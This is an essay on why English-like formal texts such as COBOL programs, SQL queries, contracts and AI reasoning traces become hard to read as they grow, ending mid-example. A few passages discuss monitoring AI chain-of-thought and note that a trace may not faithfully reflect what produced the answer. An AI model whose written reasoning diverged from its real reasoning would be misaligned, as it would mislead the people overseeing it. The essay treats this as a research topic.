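# Why English-like formal texts become hard to read as they grow

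## What English-like formal texts are, and what it means to be able to read one

An English-like formal text consists of ordinary-looking words, but strict rules fix its effect. Examples include programs in the business language COBOL, database queries in SQL, contracts, and the specifications from which engineers build software. The reasoning that AI models write out before they answer a question is a newer, closely related kind of text. The people who designed or promoted these texts often expected readers without special training to follow them, and a short sample usually makes that expectation look reasonable. But working payroll programs, commercial leases, and the reasoning of current AI models on hard problems are long. Anyone who signs, approves or relies on such a text needs to know what the whole text will do.

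### Five kinds of text

COBOL dates from 1959, when a committee of computer manufacturers and government users drew it up. Its programs consist of sentences, and IBM's *Common Business Oriented Language (COBOL) General Information* (1961) offers this one:

```
MULTIPLY STOCK-ON-HAND BY UNIT-PRICE GIVING STOCK-VALUE.
```

SQL is the standard language for putting questions to a database. Chamberlin and Boyce, in *SEQUEL*, the 1974 paper that introduced its first version, find the employees of a toy department as follows, where EMP is a table with a row for each employee:

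```
SELECT NAME
FROM EMP
WHERE DEPT = 'TOY'
```

Contracts get much of their precision from defined terms. Morgan Lewis' *Back to Basics* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes a defined term as a word, often capitalized, that carries a particular meaning throughout the agreement. In a clause from Law Insider's *As used in this section*, a "Business Day" is any day on which the New York Stock Exchange is open. A payment clause that relies on the definition might read:

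> The Buyer shall pay each invoice within ten Business Days.

A requirement is a single statement in a specification, and a specification sets out what a system must do, as distinct from how it does it:

> The system shall reorder an item when its stock falls to or below its order point.

IBM turns a rule like this one into COBOL in three ways, all of which satisfy the requirement: as two separate tests, as one test with an OR, and as a test for the opposite case. When an AI model drafts the specification, or a plan or instructions that serve the same purpose, the result is a model-written specification.

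A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, composed several miniature traces to show an AI grader how to score real ones. The problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. One of the traces goes roughly like this:

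> By the Pythagorean theorem the length is √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5. Oh, wait, that's wrong. Newton's law of triangles applies here, so I need the cube root instead, which is 2.92.

There is no such law, and the answer that follows this trace is 5.

### What makes a text formal

A compiler translates a COBOL program into machine instructions. IBM's *COBOL Program Fundamentals* (1967) lists about 250 reserved words, such as MULTIPLY and GIVING, whose meanings programmers can't change. The remaining words are names the programmer invents, which the compiler treats only as labels for places in storage. IBM explains that, given ADD DIVIDENDS TO INCOME, the machine adds whatever is in the two places, even if through some error neither holds dividends or income. A person, however, gets most of the sentence's meaning from those two names. The 1974 American standard for COBOL covers both the form of programs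 and their interpretation, so people can consult it to settle a dispute about what a sentence does.

Database queries follow rules that are just as fixed, and they can distinguish meanings that a single English phrase could have. Chamberlin and Boyce give a table in which John works in the shoe department under Bob, while Fred is listed twice, in the shoe department under Frank and in the toy department under Bob. "People who are in shoes and work for Bob" could describe either of two queries on this table. One selects names where the department is shoes AND the manager is Bob, and it returns only John, because both tests apply to the same row. The other lists the names in the shoe department, lists the names under Bob, and keeps those on both lists, so it returns John and Fred.

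Courts also follow rules when they interpret contracts. *Law Does Not Require Legalese* (2023), an essay for people who write contracts, quotes a section of California's Civil Code, unchanged in substance since 1872, that applies the same rules of interpretation to all contracts unless the code provides otherwise. A definition can completely override ordinary usage. *Do We Really Need the Defined Term “Contract”?*, from Adams Drafting, collects definitions of "Contract" from US securities filings, including one that covers oral understandings but excludes purchase orders. Courts are still much less mechanical than compilers. A lawyer commenting on *Book Review Working With Contracts* explains that if a key term has two inconsistent meanings, a jury can be asked to decide what the parties intended. Stanford Law School's *Contract Definition Language* (2021) describes computable contracts,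 which would remove that step by letting anyone determine compliance mechanically, without experts.

The meaning of a requirement depends on conventions among engineers. "Shall" marks an obligation, and "to or below" means that an item with 50 units and an order point of 50 goes on the reorder list. Some researchers want a firmer basis than convention. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) proposes adding restricted English to a formal system for specification and proof, so that experts can record how the English sentence relates to the formal one. Such systems rely on a proof checker, a program like Lean that verifies every step of a formal proof.

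Formality therefore comes in degrees. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) sorts languages into five classes of precision, from ordinary English, where almost every sentence is somewhat vague, to languages in which each text has exactly one meaning, which a machine can derive. The survey covers languages deliberately constructed by restricting a natural one, and some writers count COBOL among them. English-like formal texts are a wider group because they also include contracts, whose language nobody designed.

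A reasoning trace belongs to this group more loosely, because nothing executes it. The triangle trace would have produced 2.92 if a machine had run it as a program. Emmons and colleagues still give it full marks for legibility, because a person can follow it, and for what they call coverage, because it contains all the reasoning needed to reach 5. They distinguish both measures from faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Someone who reads a COBOL program correctly knows what the machine will do with it, whereas reading a trace correctly establishes only what the model wrote. The trace may still matter a great deal to the answer, since Emmons and colleagues argue that a model cannot succeed at sufficiently hard tasks without writing its steps down. But no published rule specifies how a given sentence in the trace will affect the outcome.

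### Local and global legibility

Local legibility is how easily a reader can say what one line or clause does, and global legibility is how easily a reader can say what the whole text does in a given case. A sample program in IBM's manual shows how much the two can differ, even in a few lines.

The program keeps stock records for a furniture maker. The record for salesmen's desks shows 50 in stock at $175 each, with a total value of $8,750. A second record reports that 25 desks have arrived and 15 have gone out. When the item codes on the two records match, the program does this:

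| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `COMPUTE STOCK-VALUE = UNIT-PRICE * (STOCK-ON-HAND + RECEIPTS - SHIPMENTS)` | Works out the value of the desks now in stock |
| `MOVE MASTER-RECORD TO UPDATED-MASTER-RECORD` | Copies the whole stock record to a new place |
| `WRITE UPDATED-MASTER-RECORD` | Writes the copy to a file |

Each statement is clear, but the output record lists 50 desks at $175 each with a total value of $10,500. That total is right for 60 desks, but none of the statements changes STOCK-ON-HAND. When IBM first introduces the formula in the manual, it notes that the formula does not change the stock figure. Four pages later, IBM uses the formula anyway in the sample program and calls the output the revised record. If the next run starts from that record, its stock count will be ten desks short. A reader who checks the lines one at a time will not find the fault, because no single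 line is wrong.

"Legibility" has other meanings in the literature. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, use it only for visual matters such as spacing and indentation, and use "readability" for the effects of structure and wording. Kuhn comes closer to the distinction between local and global by describing a class of languages whose single sentences read naturally but whose whole documents do not. However, this is a criticism of style, since the documents are clumsy and repetitive but can still be easy to understand correctly.

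How much of a text a reader must consult to understand one line depends largely on its structure. The scope of a condition, exception or name is the stretch of text that it governs. *Lexical Scope for Contracts* (2018) sets out drafting rules that make the scope of a definition depend on where it appears: in general it applies to its own subdivision and those beneath it, and never to the ones above. Nesting means placing one condition, query or clause inside another, as Chamberlin and Boyce do to find the items sold by departments on the second floor:

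```
SELECT ITEM FROM SALES WHERE DEPT =
    SELECT DEPT FROM LOC WHERE FLOOR = '2'
```

In present-day SQL, the author can instead write the inner query separately as a named subquery, or common table expression, and refer to it in the outer query by a name such as `second_floor_departments`. English has a particularly awkward form of nesting called center-embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, so the reader must hold the first half in memory: "The tenant may, if the landlord, having received notice, does not object, sublet the flat."

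### What a reader may have to do

To audit a text is to read it in order to decide whether it does what it should, and to find the faults if it does not. That is more than most people mean by being able to read something. The stock program can serve for four different tasks:

- Paraphrase a line. Almost anyone can do this with the table above, and probably without its right-hand column.
- Predict an outcome. To say what the new record will show for the desks, a reader has to carry four numbers through the statements and notice which of them never changes.
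- Find a fault. The reader must also know what the record is for. A value of $10,500 is fine in a one-off report and harmful in a file that feeds the next run.
- Make a safe change. The obvious repair is to add the receipts to STOCK-ON-HAND and subtract the shipments. If the repair goes in before the COMPUTE statement, the program counts the transactions twice and values the desks at $12,250. It has to go after that statement and before the MOVE.

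A reader could paraphrase a text correctly but fail to repair it, so whether a text is readable depends on the task. Researchers on programming have long separated such tasks. *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* lists comprehension, debugging and modification as distinct activities that any account of programmers must explain. Experiments have covered some of these tasks more than others. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies that compared ways of writing code. Participants explained what the code does in 18 studies and answered questions about it, often by predicting its output, in 27. They had to find and fix bugs in only ten studies and modify a working program in eight. Nine studies relied only on participants' opinions, which the reviewers call a clear threat to validity.

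*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) compared a score computed from program code with people's ratings of how easy the code was to understand. Over four studies and 203 snippets, the average correlation was −0.29, with single studies ranging from −0.57 to −0.04. Code with higher complexity scores tended to get worse ratings, as expected, but the relation is too weak for the score to replace human readers, and the ratings are themselves only opinions.

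### Who the reader is

People who call a text readable often don't specify for whom. A layperson knows neither the subject nor the notation. A domain expert, such as an accountant reading a payroll program, knows what the result should be but has not studied the rules. Chamberlin and Boyce designed their language for such experts, giving accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners as examples. A trained specialist, such as a programmer or a contracts lawyer, knows the rules but may know little about the business. These groups are easily confused, as in IBM's 1967 handbook. According to its introduction, good COBOL programs are easy for both programmers and non-programmers to read, but according to its preface, anyone using the handbook to learn to read COBOL should already have programming experience.

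The reader can also be another program. A compiler would accept the three stock statements, because each obeys the rules and the compiler has no information about what the record is for. An AI model that monitors another model's reasoning is closer to a person in what it can notice. Emmons and colleagues measure whether a human could follow a trace, and treat the result as a lower bound because an AI monitor might understand a trace that no person can.

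### The question in testable form

An experiment can show how length and nesting affect different readers if it varies one or the other, keeps the task the same, and records each group's share of correct answers and time taken. Neither measure is much use alone. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) measures time until the participant finishes, whether or not the answer is right, so a reader who gives up early looks fast. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) surveyed the field and found that correctness and time were the most common combination of measures, though only 23 papers used it.

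Length and nesting also need separate tests, because a list of two hundred independent rules is long but flat, while a ten-line query can be nested five levels deep. If readers predict outcomes and find faults as accurately in a long text as in a short one, and the time they take grows no faster than the length, the text is still globally legible. If they can still paraphrase single lines correctly but predict outcomes less accurately, it is only locally legible.

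## What the designers of COBOL and SQL promised, and what happened

Sales brochures, manuals, a research paper and several sets of recollections record what the designers of COBOL and SQL expected English words to do. A historian can use these sources to establish what the designers intended and how widely organizations adopted the languages. It is much harder to find out how well people understood the programs, because a manager who misreads a program usually leaves no record of the mistake. Only a comprehension test would reveal such mistakes, and the designers of COBOL never ran one.

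### FLOW-MATIC and the managers

One of COBOL's main ancestors was FLOW-MATIC, a business language that Grace Hopper and her staff developed in the 1950s for Remington Rand's UNIVAC computers. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) explained that business seemed to need English because people who processed payrolls and inventories had no common notation, and few had much training in mathematics. Engineers in Berlin and Tokyo, by contrast, already shared a notation in which "SIN" meant sine. Hopper's group wrote out what more than 500 business programs did and found about 30 verbs that seemed to cover the work.

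In December 1953 Hopper proposed to management that business programs be written in English statements. Management replied that computers couldn't understand English words. Hopper, who wanted the words for the people, answered that she never expected a computer to understand anything and that the compiler only had to compare bit patterns. History of Information's *Grace Hopper Writes "Flow-Matic" for the UNIVAC II* quotes her recalling that she was told to "throw those symbols out" and challenging anyone who preferred mathematical symbols to try teaching them to a vice-president, a colonel or an admiral.

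By January 1955 she had a formal proposal, and her staff then built a pilot compiler that accepted at most 20 statements. They put a short program on the back of the report and invited management to the machine room to see it run. The thirteen-line program names an inventory file and a price file as inputs and a priced inventory file as the output. It compares a product number from one input file with one from the other and then branches: "IF GREATER, GO TO OPERATION 10; IF EQUAL, GO TO OPERATION 5". Otherwise it goes to operation 2. The other lines copy an item, write it to a fourth file, jump to operation 8, rewind the price file, close the two output files and stop.

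The program sounds like instructions to a stock clerk when read aloud, but it is hard to follow. If a product appears in both files, the machine goes to operation 5. The published talk doesn't number the operations, so a reader can't tell where operation 5 begins. The output is a priced inventory, yet no line attaches a price to anything. Hopper was probably quoting a shortened version. Either way, the managers at the demonstration only had to watch the program run, which they could do without tracing its jumps.

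The group then replaced all the English words with French ones and offered to run the program again, then did the same in German. The programmers saw this as substituting bit patterns, but the managers found it absurd that a computer built in Philadelphia should understand French or German. The group spent four months assuring them that it would never program in anything but English. If the story is accurate, the English words had misled the people Hopper wanted to help, since the managers seem to have believed that the machine understood the words. Hopper told the story 23 years later, to a laughing audience, so she may have embellished some details, but her technical point doesn't depend on them. She concluded that FLOW-MATIC was "never anything but a code" because translating the words left the program unchanged.

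The company's sales material was less careful. The Computer History Museum's *Introducing a New Language for Automatic Programming Univac Flow-Matic* describes a brochure with seven numbered boxes, each promising a saving. *FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958), a manual from Remington Rand's parent company, Sperry Rand, introduces a "revolutionary new programming aid". Remington Rand's *UNIVAC Solid State 90 General Description* (1959) goes further, promising managers that programming in English statements will give them more control through "a complete and comprehensible mode of communication" with their computer staff, as well as shorter training and less time testing programs. A company could have measured all of these benefits, but sales material is evidence only that the seller thought managers wanted them.

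Ben Allen's 2018 article *Common Language* argues that English keywords helped adoption by showing managers what kind of thing a program was, even though they didn't enable managers to understand any particular piece of code. Hopper's demonstration fits this account well. Anyone could see from the thirteen lines that a program is a series of orders about files and products, and a manager who saw that might approve a budget for it. Her group renamed the compiler's internal "lists" as "files" because they thought management wouldn't know what a list was. The French and German episode suggests, though, that what managers learned about programs from the English words was partly wrong.

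### A language for managers to read, and no test

Work on COBOL began at a Pentagon meeting in May 1959. The language took a good deal from FLOW-MATIC. HOPL's *FLOW-MATIC*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, lists English-like names for data, statements that begin with an English verb, and the separation of data descriptions from procedures.

Jean Sammet chaired both the task group on COBOL's statements and the editing committee, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Jean E. Sammet*. Her 1978 history of the project, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, recounts that the designers intended and expected novice programmers to use COBOL and managers to read it. The use of English was a fundamental conclusion of the Pentagon meeting, and the designers thought it would make the language readable to managers. They concentrated on making COBOL easy to read, gave little thought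 to whether it would be easy to learn, and "never provided any criteria or tests for readability".

So the designers wanted managers to read programs, not just to get the general impression that Allen describes. Sammet's admission shows only that the committee had no test in place to find out whether managers did so, not that they failed to. The committee could have run a simple test by giving ten managers a payroll program and asking what it would pay an employee who had worked 46 hours.

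Some design decisions show how confident the committee was. At the 1978 conference, Paul Abrahams asked why COBOL didn't allow comments in the Data Division, the part of a program that describes its records. Sammet replied that the designers hadn't thought comments were necessary there. She also recalled that programmers in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden had kept COBOL's English keywords but used their own names for data, and she left her readers to imagine the effect on readability. The worry is fair because human readers depend so much on the names.

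COBOL's success is no substitute for the missing test. XPUB also includes a question from the conference about whether the language would have survived if the Department of Defense hadn't required it on all machines. Whatever the answer, a manufacturer that wanted government business had a reason to supply COBOL whether or not managers could read it.

Later writers have often treated COBOL's failure as settled. In *Business Readable DSL*, Fowler (2008) proposed a "COBOL inference" for any scheme that promises software without programmers, which is to ask why it would succeed where COBOL failed. Fowler explains the failures by saying that programming takes a particular turn of mind, including the ability to organize many precise instructions, which English keywords don't supply. But the inference concerns writing programs, and managers were promised that they could read them. A person might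 be able to follow a program that they could never have written. Whether managers could read COBOL programs is still an open historical question, and Fowler's argument gives only indirect grounds for doubt.

### SEQUEL and the accountants

SQL began as an attempt to make Edgar Codd's ideas easier to use. In 1970 Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed storing data as plain tables, and he then designed a query language that relied on the notation of mathematical logic. *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997) is a transcript of a day of recollections by the people who built IBM's first systems of this kind. One of them, Irv Traiger, said he and a colleague or two had tried to read Codd's 1970 paper and could not understand it. He also remembered that the head of their department used to wonder how Codd could expect everybody to write queries in such a language.

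Chamberlin and Boyce wanted something simpler because software was becoming expensive and the computer industry needed users who weren't computer specialists. They thought people who consulted a database too rarely to learn a query language would be better off with menus or ordinary English. They intended SEQUEL for professional programmers and for experts in other fields, such as accountants and architects, who would be willing to learn a reasonably simple language.

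They made their case by comparison. One of their examples asks for the total volume of type A items sold by departments on the second floor. In a language like Codd's, it looks like this, where ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and":

```
SUM { x[VOL] ∈ SALES :
  (∃y ∈ CLASS)((y[ITEM] = x[ITEM]) ∧ (y[TYPE] = 'A'))
  ∧ (∃z ∈ LOC)((z[DEPT] = x[DEPT]) ∧ (z[FLOOR] = '2')) }
```

The writer has to set up three variables that run through three tables, understand the logical symbols, and spell out how the rows of each table connect. The SEQUEL version uses one pattern three times:

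```
SELECT SUM(VOL)
FROM SALES
WHERE ITEM =
    SELECT ITEM
    FROM CLASS
    WHERE TYPE = 'A'
AND DEPT =
    SELECT DEPT
    FROM LOC
    WHERE FLOOR = '2'
```

An accountant would surely prefer the second, but its English words don't show which query the condition beginning with AND belongs to. The reader knows from the indentation that it belongs to the outer query about sales. On a single line, it could just as well be a further condition on the table of item types. Chamberlin and Boyce noticed the problem and suggested that in practice a semicolon might close each block, which would put one semicolon after `'A'` and two after `'2'`. With three blocks, the reader already needs layout or punctuation to see where each condition ends.

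A later example asks for employees who earn more than their managers. Here the inner query has to refer back to the employee whom the outer query is considering at that moment, so the outer query needs a label, `B1`:

```
B1: SELECT NAME
    FROM EMP
    WHERE SAL >
        SELECT SAL
        FROM EMP
        WHERE NAME = B1.MGR
```

The English question takes seven words and is hard to misunderstand. To follow the query, a reader must see that it uses EMP in two ways, first as the list of employees and then as the list in which to look up each employee's manager.

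Chamberlin and Boyce said they were not suggesting that really complex queries would be simple to express in SEQUEL, but they expected such queries to be uncommon. Donald Knuth had found in 1971 that most statements in FORTRAN programs were rather simple, and Chamberlin and Boyce believed that the same was true of database queries. They gave no count of real queries to support this, and the analogy is questionable. Knuth's finding concerned single statements, and a program made of simple statements can still be hard to follow as a whole. A query with several blocks is more like a small program than a single statement.

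### Chamberlin's verdict

Twenty-one years later, Chamberlin told the reunion that the team had expected to open up databases to people who couldn't program, but had less effect there than they had hoped (*System R*, a chapter of the reunion transcript). In his opinion, it took graphical interfaces, and Apple in particular, to do that. SQL succeeded instead among programmers, who embedded it in programs written in other languages and used it as a common medium between different systems.

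Chamberlin had no survey of users to go on, but he had followed the language for two decades and was conceding that his own project had missed its aim. He may have been too hard on the team when he said that they had paid no attention to embedding the language in other languages. *SEQUEL 2* (Griffiths, Lorie and colleagues, 1976), which Chamberlin co-wrote, explained how to couple it to a host programming language and named application programmers among its users. The designers had expected programmers to use the language from the start, but they had also expected accountants and architects, and fewer of them used it than the designers had hoped.

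In *An Interview with Donald D. Chamberlin* (Frana, 2001), Chamberlin said that Codd's ideas were simple, but the Greek letters and logical symbols made them appear difficult. Keywords that people could type and read were a breakthrough, in his view, because they let people see the simplicity. The change "just made them look simple" without simplifying the ideas themselves. He also said that words like "select", "from" and "where" give a reader a pretty good idea of what a query is about. That is probably right, and it is close to what Allen says about COBOL and managers, but a reader who knows what a query is about may still not know which rows it will return.

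IBM tested its language on people, which the COBOL committee hadn't done. Phyllis Reisner taught it to college students and recorded how well they learned it. The designers themselves worked more informally. Chamberlin told Frana about a "query game" in which he or Boyce would think up a question and the other would try to express it in a computer language. The game was a good way to find out what a language could express, but both players were experts, and they were writing queries rather than reading them.

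Meanwhile, SQL grew from the 24 pages of the 1974 paper to an international standard of about 1,600 pages by 1995. A reader doesn't need most of those pages for a short query, but a query written by a stranger might use any of the constructions they describe. In the 1983 talk *Relational Database Management*, the database specialist Chris Date already called SQL the COBOL of relational databases, in both good and bad senses. He expected it to become at least an unofficial standard, and it did. *50 years of queries* (2024), a review of Chamberlin's own history of the language, credits standardization and commercial products with an important part in SQL's growth. As with COBOL, companies had many reasons to adopt SQL besides how easily an accountant could read it.

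### In defence of COBOL

Many computer scientists regarded COBOL as bad almost by definition, which has made its readability harder to judge. In his 1985 article *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, Shneiderman tried to separate the language's real faults from the prejudice against it after talking to 30 or 40 computer scientists and data-processing professionals.

They agreed most strongly about how COBOL handled data. It let a programmer group unlike items, such as a name, a date and a salary, into one record, and describe the records apart from the instructions that used them. Pascal and other languages took up the idea. Shneiderman also praised COBOL for letting programmers divide a program into named paragraphs, copy standard passages from a shared library, and move programs between different manufacturers' machines. Named paragraphs and standard passages help readers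 as well as writers, because a reader who has seen a passage before doesn't have to work it out again.

Shneiderman judged the most serious fault to be that early COBOL had no procedures with their own private variables. Every name was visible throughout the program, so two programmers working together had to avoid using the same name for different values, and a reader who wanted to know what could change a value had to consider the whole program. Smaller complaints were that the PERFORM statement names a paragraph to carry out, which the reader must then find, and that the period ending a condition is easy to miss. These faults make it harder to work out how the sentences act together, though not to understand any single sentence.

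Shneiderman also doubted that managers could read COBOL programs. The designers apparently believed that English-like statements would let non-programmers do so, but what a program means is at least as hard to grasp as the form it is written in. Shneiderman nevertheless put "readable language" first in a list of COBOL's contributions. The two judgements are compatible if the readers who benefited were programmers.

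Shneiderman traced much of the scorn for COBOL to the distance between academic computer scientists and people in industry and government. No academic computer scientists helped to design COBOL, though hardly any existed in 1959. When a leading computing journal gave an issue to COBOL in 1962, people in industry and government wrote all 13 papers, and only four of the papers cited any earlier work. Academics tended to prefer mathematical notation and to find business problems dull. One expert on programming languages, asked for an opinion, replied "What's COBOL?" Another called it terrible and ugly but had trouble saying why. Shneiderman offered a half-serious "Theory Conjecture" that computer scientists like the theory of programming languages but find fault with any widely used language.

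Shneiderman also objected to a textbook that gave payroll as an example of a relatively simple problem, replying that anyone who had written a serious payroll program would hardly call it simple. Some of the difficulty of reading such a program may come from the tax rules, union agreements and exceptions it has to carry out, which would make it hard to follow in any language. To blame COBOL, one would need to compare programs that do the same job in different languages, and Shneiderman's interviews can't provide that comparison.

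The historian Mar Hicks made a related defence of COBOL in the 2020 essay *Built to Last*. That spring, pandemic claims had overwhelmed unemployment systems in several US states, and officials had blamed old COBOL code. Hicks argued that programmers had long looked down on COBOL partly because a language that outsiders could learn threatened their profession's prestige. In Hicks's view, the states' real failing was that they had neglected maintenance. On this account, an organization can find a program unreadable simply because it has let go of the people who knew how to read it.

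The defence of COBOL answers the cruder attacks. A professor's contempt is not evidence that COBOL programs are hard to follow, and a system that fails after years of neglect doesn't prove much about the language it is written in. But neither Shneiderman nor Hicks shows that the original promise was kept. The designers had hoped that a manager could read a program without skilled people to help, and Hicks's argument depends on such people staying with a system for years.

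### Who reads old COBOL now

Shneiderman ended by listing the research that COBOL needed, including experiments with professional programmers on nesting, indentation, naming and modular design. Twenty-six years after the committee had set out to make a readable language, he was still asking for tested advice on how to write readable programs in it. He also wanted better tools, because companies could not easily search, interpret or modify their enormous and valuable libraries of COBOL programs. He thought that expert systems, then the leading form of AI, might help.

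IBM announced watsonx Code Assistant for Z in 2023 to help its mainframe customers translate COBOL into Java, and later added plain-English explanations of existing programs. General-purpose coding models can also explain COBOL. These tools can give a manager an account of what a whole program is for and how its parts fit together, which the English keywords alone did not. But the explanation is separate from the code that the machine runs, so a manager who reads only the explanation depends on the model having followed every jump and every change to a shared variable. To check this, the organization still needs someone who can read the COBOL, or a set of test cases whose correct results it already knows.

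## Why resemblance to English stops helping

When someone checks a COBOL program or an SQL query carefully, its English wording is no help in some places and misleading in others. Most of the trouble comes from conditions whose end is hard to see, ordinary words with technical meanings, passages that depend on text elsewhere, and rules that affect one another. A few lines of code are enough to show each of these problems, but it is harder to say how much the English wording causes them, because several also occur in notations that look nothing like English.

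### Conditions with no visible end

People usually judge from the sense of a sentence how far an "if" extends. A COBOL compiler goes by fixed rules, and in early COBOL a period ended every condition that was still open. Sellink and Verhoef (1997), in *Reflections on the evolution of COBOL*, discuss a nested condition from a Dutch programming manual of 1982. The manual gives only placeholders. With the handling of an order filled in, the sentence looks like this:

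```
IF ORDER-IS-VALID
    PERFORM LOG-ORDER
    IF ITEM-IN-STOCK
        IF ORDER-IS-URGENT
            PERFORM SEND-BY-COURIER
        ELSE PERFORM SEND-BY-POST
    ELSE PERFORM BACK-ORDER.
```

If the order is invalid, the machine skips the whole sentence. Otherwise it logs the order and checks the stock. If the item is out of stock, the machine makes a back order; if not, it chooses courier or post based on how urgent the order is.

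The indentation shows all this, but the compiler ignores it. It gives each ELSE to the nearest earlier IF that is still open and has no ELSE yet. Suppose a programmer deletes `ELSE PERFORM SEND-BY-POST` because another program now handles the post. The remaining ELSE still lines up with the stock test, but it now belongs to the test for urgency. The program used to make a back order when the item was out of stock. Now it makes one when the item is in stock and the order isn't urgent. The 1985 standard states the rule about ELSE, along with similar cases, in a single sentence of 61 words. Sellink and Verhoef remark that a reader has to take even that sentence apart to understand it, although it is plain English.

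The manual advised programmers to replace nested conditions with a series of simple ones. Its replacement, as Sellink and Verhoef print it, contains two mistakes. It tests the second condition where it should test the opposite, which here would mean back-ordering exactly the items that are in stock, and its jumps lead to a label R1041 when the only label in the code is R1014. A correct version for the order program would be:

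```
    IF ORDER-IS-VALID
        PERFORM LOG-ORDER
    ELSE GO TO R1014.
    IF NOT ITEM-IN-STOCK
        PERFORM BACK-ORDER
        GO TO R1014.
    IF ORDER-IS-URGENT
        PERFORM SEND-BY-COURIER
    ELSE PERFORM SEND-BY-POST.
R1014.
```

The mistakes may only be copying errors, but two specialists missed them while writing about how hard such code is to read.

Sellink and Verhoef's other example comes from Debis Systemhaus, a German software company that was preparing programs for the year 2000. The program stored years as two digits, and a conversion tool inserted four lines to work out the century. With the German names translated, the result was:

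```
    IF DELIVERY-YEAR < 50
        MOVE 20 TO DELIVERY-CENTURY
    ELSE
        MOVE 19 TO DELIVERY-CENTURY

    MOVE AMOUNT TO POSTED-AMOUNT
    MOVE QUANTITY TO POSTED-QUANTITY
    WRITE POSTING-FILE
        FROM POSTING-RECORD.
```

The blank line suggests that the old code starts afresh after the new lines. But the tool put no period after the fourth line, so the three original statements became part of the ELSE:

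| Delivery year | Century | Copies the amount and quantity and writes the record? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | Yes |
| 49 | 20 | No |

The program handles a delivery in 1999 the same way as year 50, so it passes any test that uses dates from the 1990s. A delivery in 2000 has the year 00, which the program handles the same way as year 49. It gets the century right, which was the tool's only purpose, but then fails to record the delivery. The compiler reports no error because the code is a valid COBOL sentence.

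A period after the fourth line would repair this program but could break a similar one. Suppose the three original statements had stood inside a condition, `IF AMOUNT > 0`, so that the program recorded only positive amounts. The new period would close that condition too, and the program would start writing records for amounts of zero. END-IF, which the 1985 standard introduced, closes only the nearest open IF:

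```
    IF AMOUNT > 0
        IF DELIVERY-YEAR < 50
            MOVE 20 TO DELIVERY-CENTURY
        ELSE
            MOVE 19 TO DELIVERY-CENTURY
        END-IF
        MOVE AMOUNT TO POSTED-AMOUNT
        MOVE QUANTITY TO POSTED-QUANTITY
        WRITE POSTING-FILE
            FROM POSTING-RECORD.
```

If the amount is positive, years 49 and 50 now both produce a record with the right century, and if it is zero, nothing happens. The inserted lines work equally well in the simpler program.

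Sellink and Verhoef blame the missing marker on the decision to imitate English. Ordinary prose has no word for "the condition ends here", so a language modelled on prose did without one. They argue that when a sentence becomes too complicated to read, people start to parse it, breaking it into pieces and working out how they fit together. At that point they need markers more than natural phrasing. This is a good explanation of why COBOL lacked END-IF for 25 years, but it doesn't show that English wording makes the missing marker harder to cope with. The programming language C, which is mostly braces and operators, also attaches an `else` to the nearest open `if`, and misleading indentation can confuse readers in the same way.

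### Familiar words with technical meanings

Sellink and Verhoef illustrate how close COBOL comes to natural language with a sentence that begins `IF X EQUALS 3 OR 4` and goes on to `MULTIPLY Y BY 2`. An English speaker would expect the second part to double Y, but this form of MULTIPLY stores the product in whatever follows BY, so the programmer has to write `MULTIPLY 2 BY Y`. A standard compiler would reject the printed version because it can't store a result in the number 2.

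The first part is fine, but adding a NOT makes it misleading. Most people would take `IF X NOT = 3 OR 4` to mean that X is neither 3 nor 4. Under COBOL's rules for abbreviated conditions, it means that X is not 3 or X is not 4, which is true of every number. This mistake is worse than the one with MULTIPLY because the program compiles and runs.

SQL has similar traps. In the table of employees from Chamberlin and Boyce, AND found only John in shoes under Bob, while the intersection of two lists of names also included Fred. The last two columns here show why:

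| NAME | DEPT | MGR | In shoes? | Under Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Shoe | Bob | yes | yes |
| Fred | Shoe | Frank | yes | no |
| Fred | Toy | Bob | no | yes |
| Bill | Toy | Frank | no | no |

John has both yeses in one row, as AND requires. Fred's two come from different rows, which is enough for intersection.

A request for "the people in shoes and toys" can produce three different answers from the same table. The person asking probably wants everybody in either department (John, Fred and Bill), which requires OR in SQL. A query with AND returns nobody, because no row has two departments. An intersection returns Fred, the only person who works in both.

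The word "any" is also ambiguous. One of Chamberlin and Boyce's questions asks for employees who earn more than "any employee in the shoe department", which they correctly translate as `SAL > ALL`. Suppose the shoe department has two employees, with salaries of 8,000 and 12,000. Someone who earns 10,000 doesn't earn more than both, so they stay off the list. If the writer leaves out ALL, the comparison means "more than some" in SEQUEL, and that person goes on the list. Later versions of SQL added a keyword ANY, which also means "some", so anyone who copies "any" from the English question into the query will get the wrong answer.

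Familiar words can be riskier than strange symbols, at least for people with no training, because a reader knows to look up ∩ when they first meet it but sees no need to look up AND. In *Programming a computer in English* (1990), the AI researcher John McCarthy compared COBOL to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs".

I. D. Hill had already raised this kind of doubt in the title of a 1972 article, which asked whether it would really be so nice to program computers in everyday English. In *Simple-English for Data Base Communication*, Moyne (1977) argued that English-like query languages are normally harder to learn and use than artificial languages that don't claim to resemble English. He concluded that English likeness and ease of learning might be contradictory notions. He blamed the restrictions that English-like languages place on users, and the examples above support this. A person who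 already knows English still has to learn which parts of it the machine accepts, and which of those parts have a different meaning there.

### Text that depends on other text

Shneiderman's complaints about paragraphs that a reader has to hunt for, and about names visible throughout a program, are easier to appreciate with an example. This passage handles one invoice:

```
PERFORM APPLY-DISCOUNT.
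PERFORM ADD-TAX.
PERFORM PRINT-INVOICE.
```

The first two paragraphs might be hundreds of lines away:

```
APPLY-DISCOUNT.
    IF TOTAL > 500
        MULTIPLY RATE BY TOTAL.

ADD-TAX.
    MOVE 1.20 TO RATE.
    MULTIPLY RATE BY TOTAL.
```

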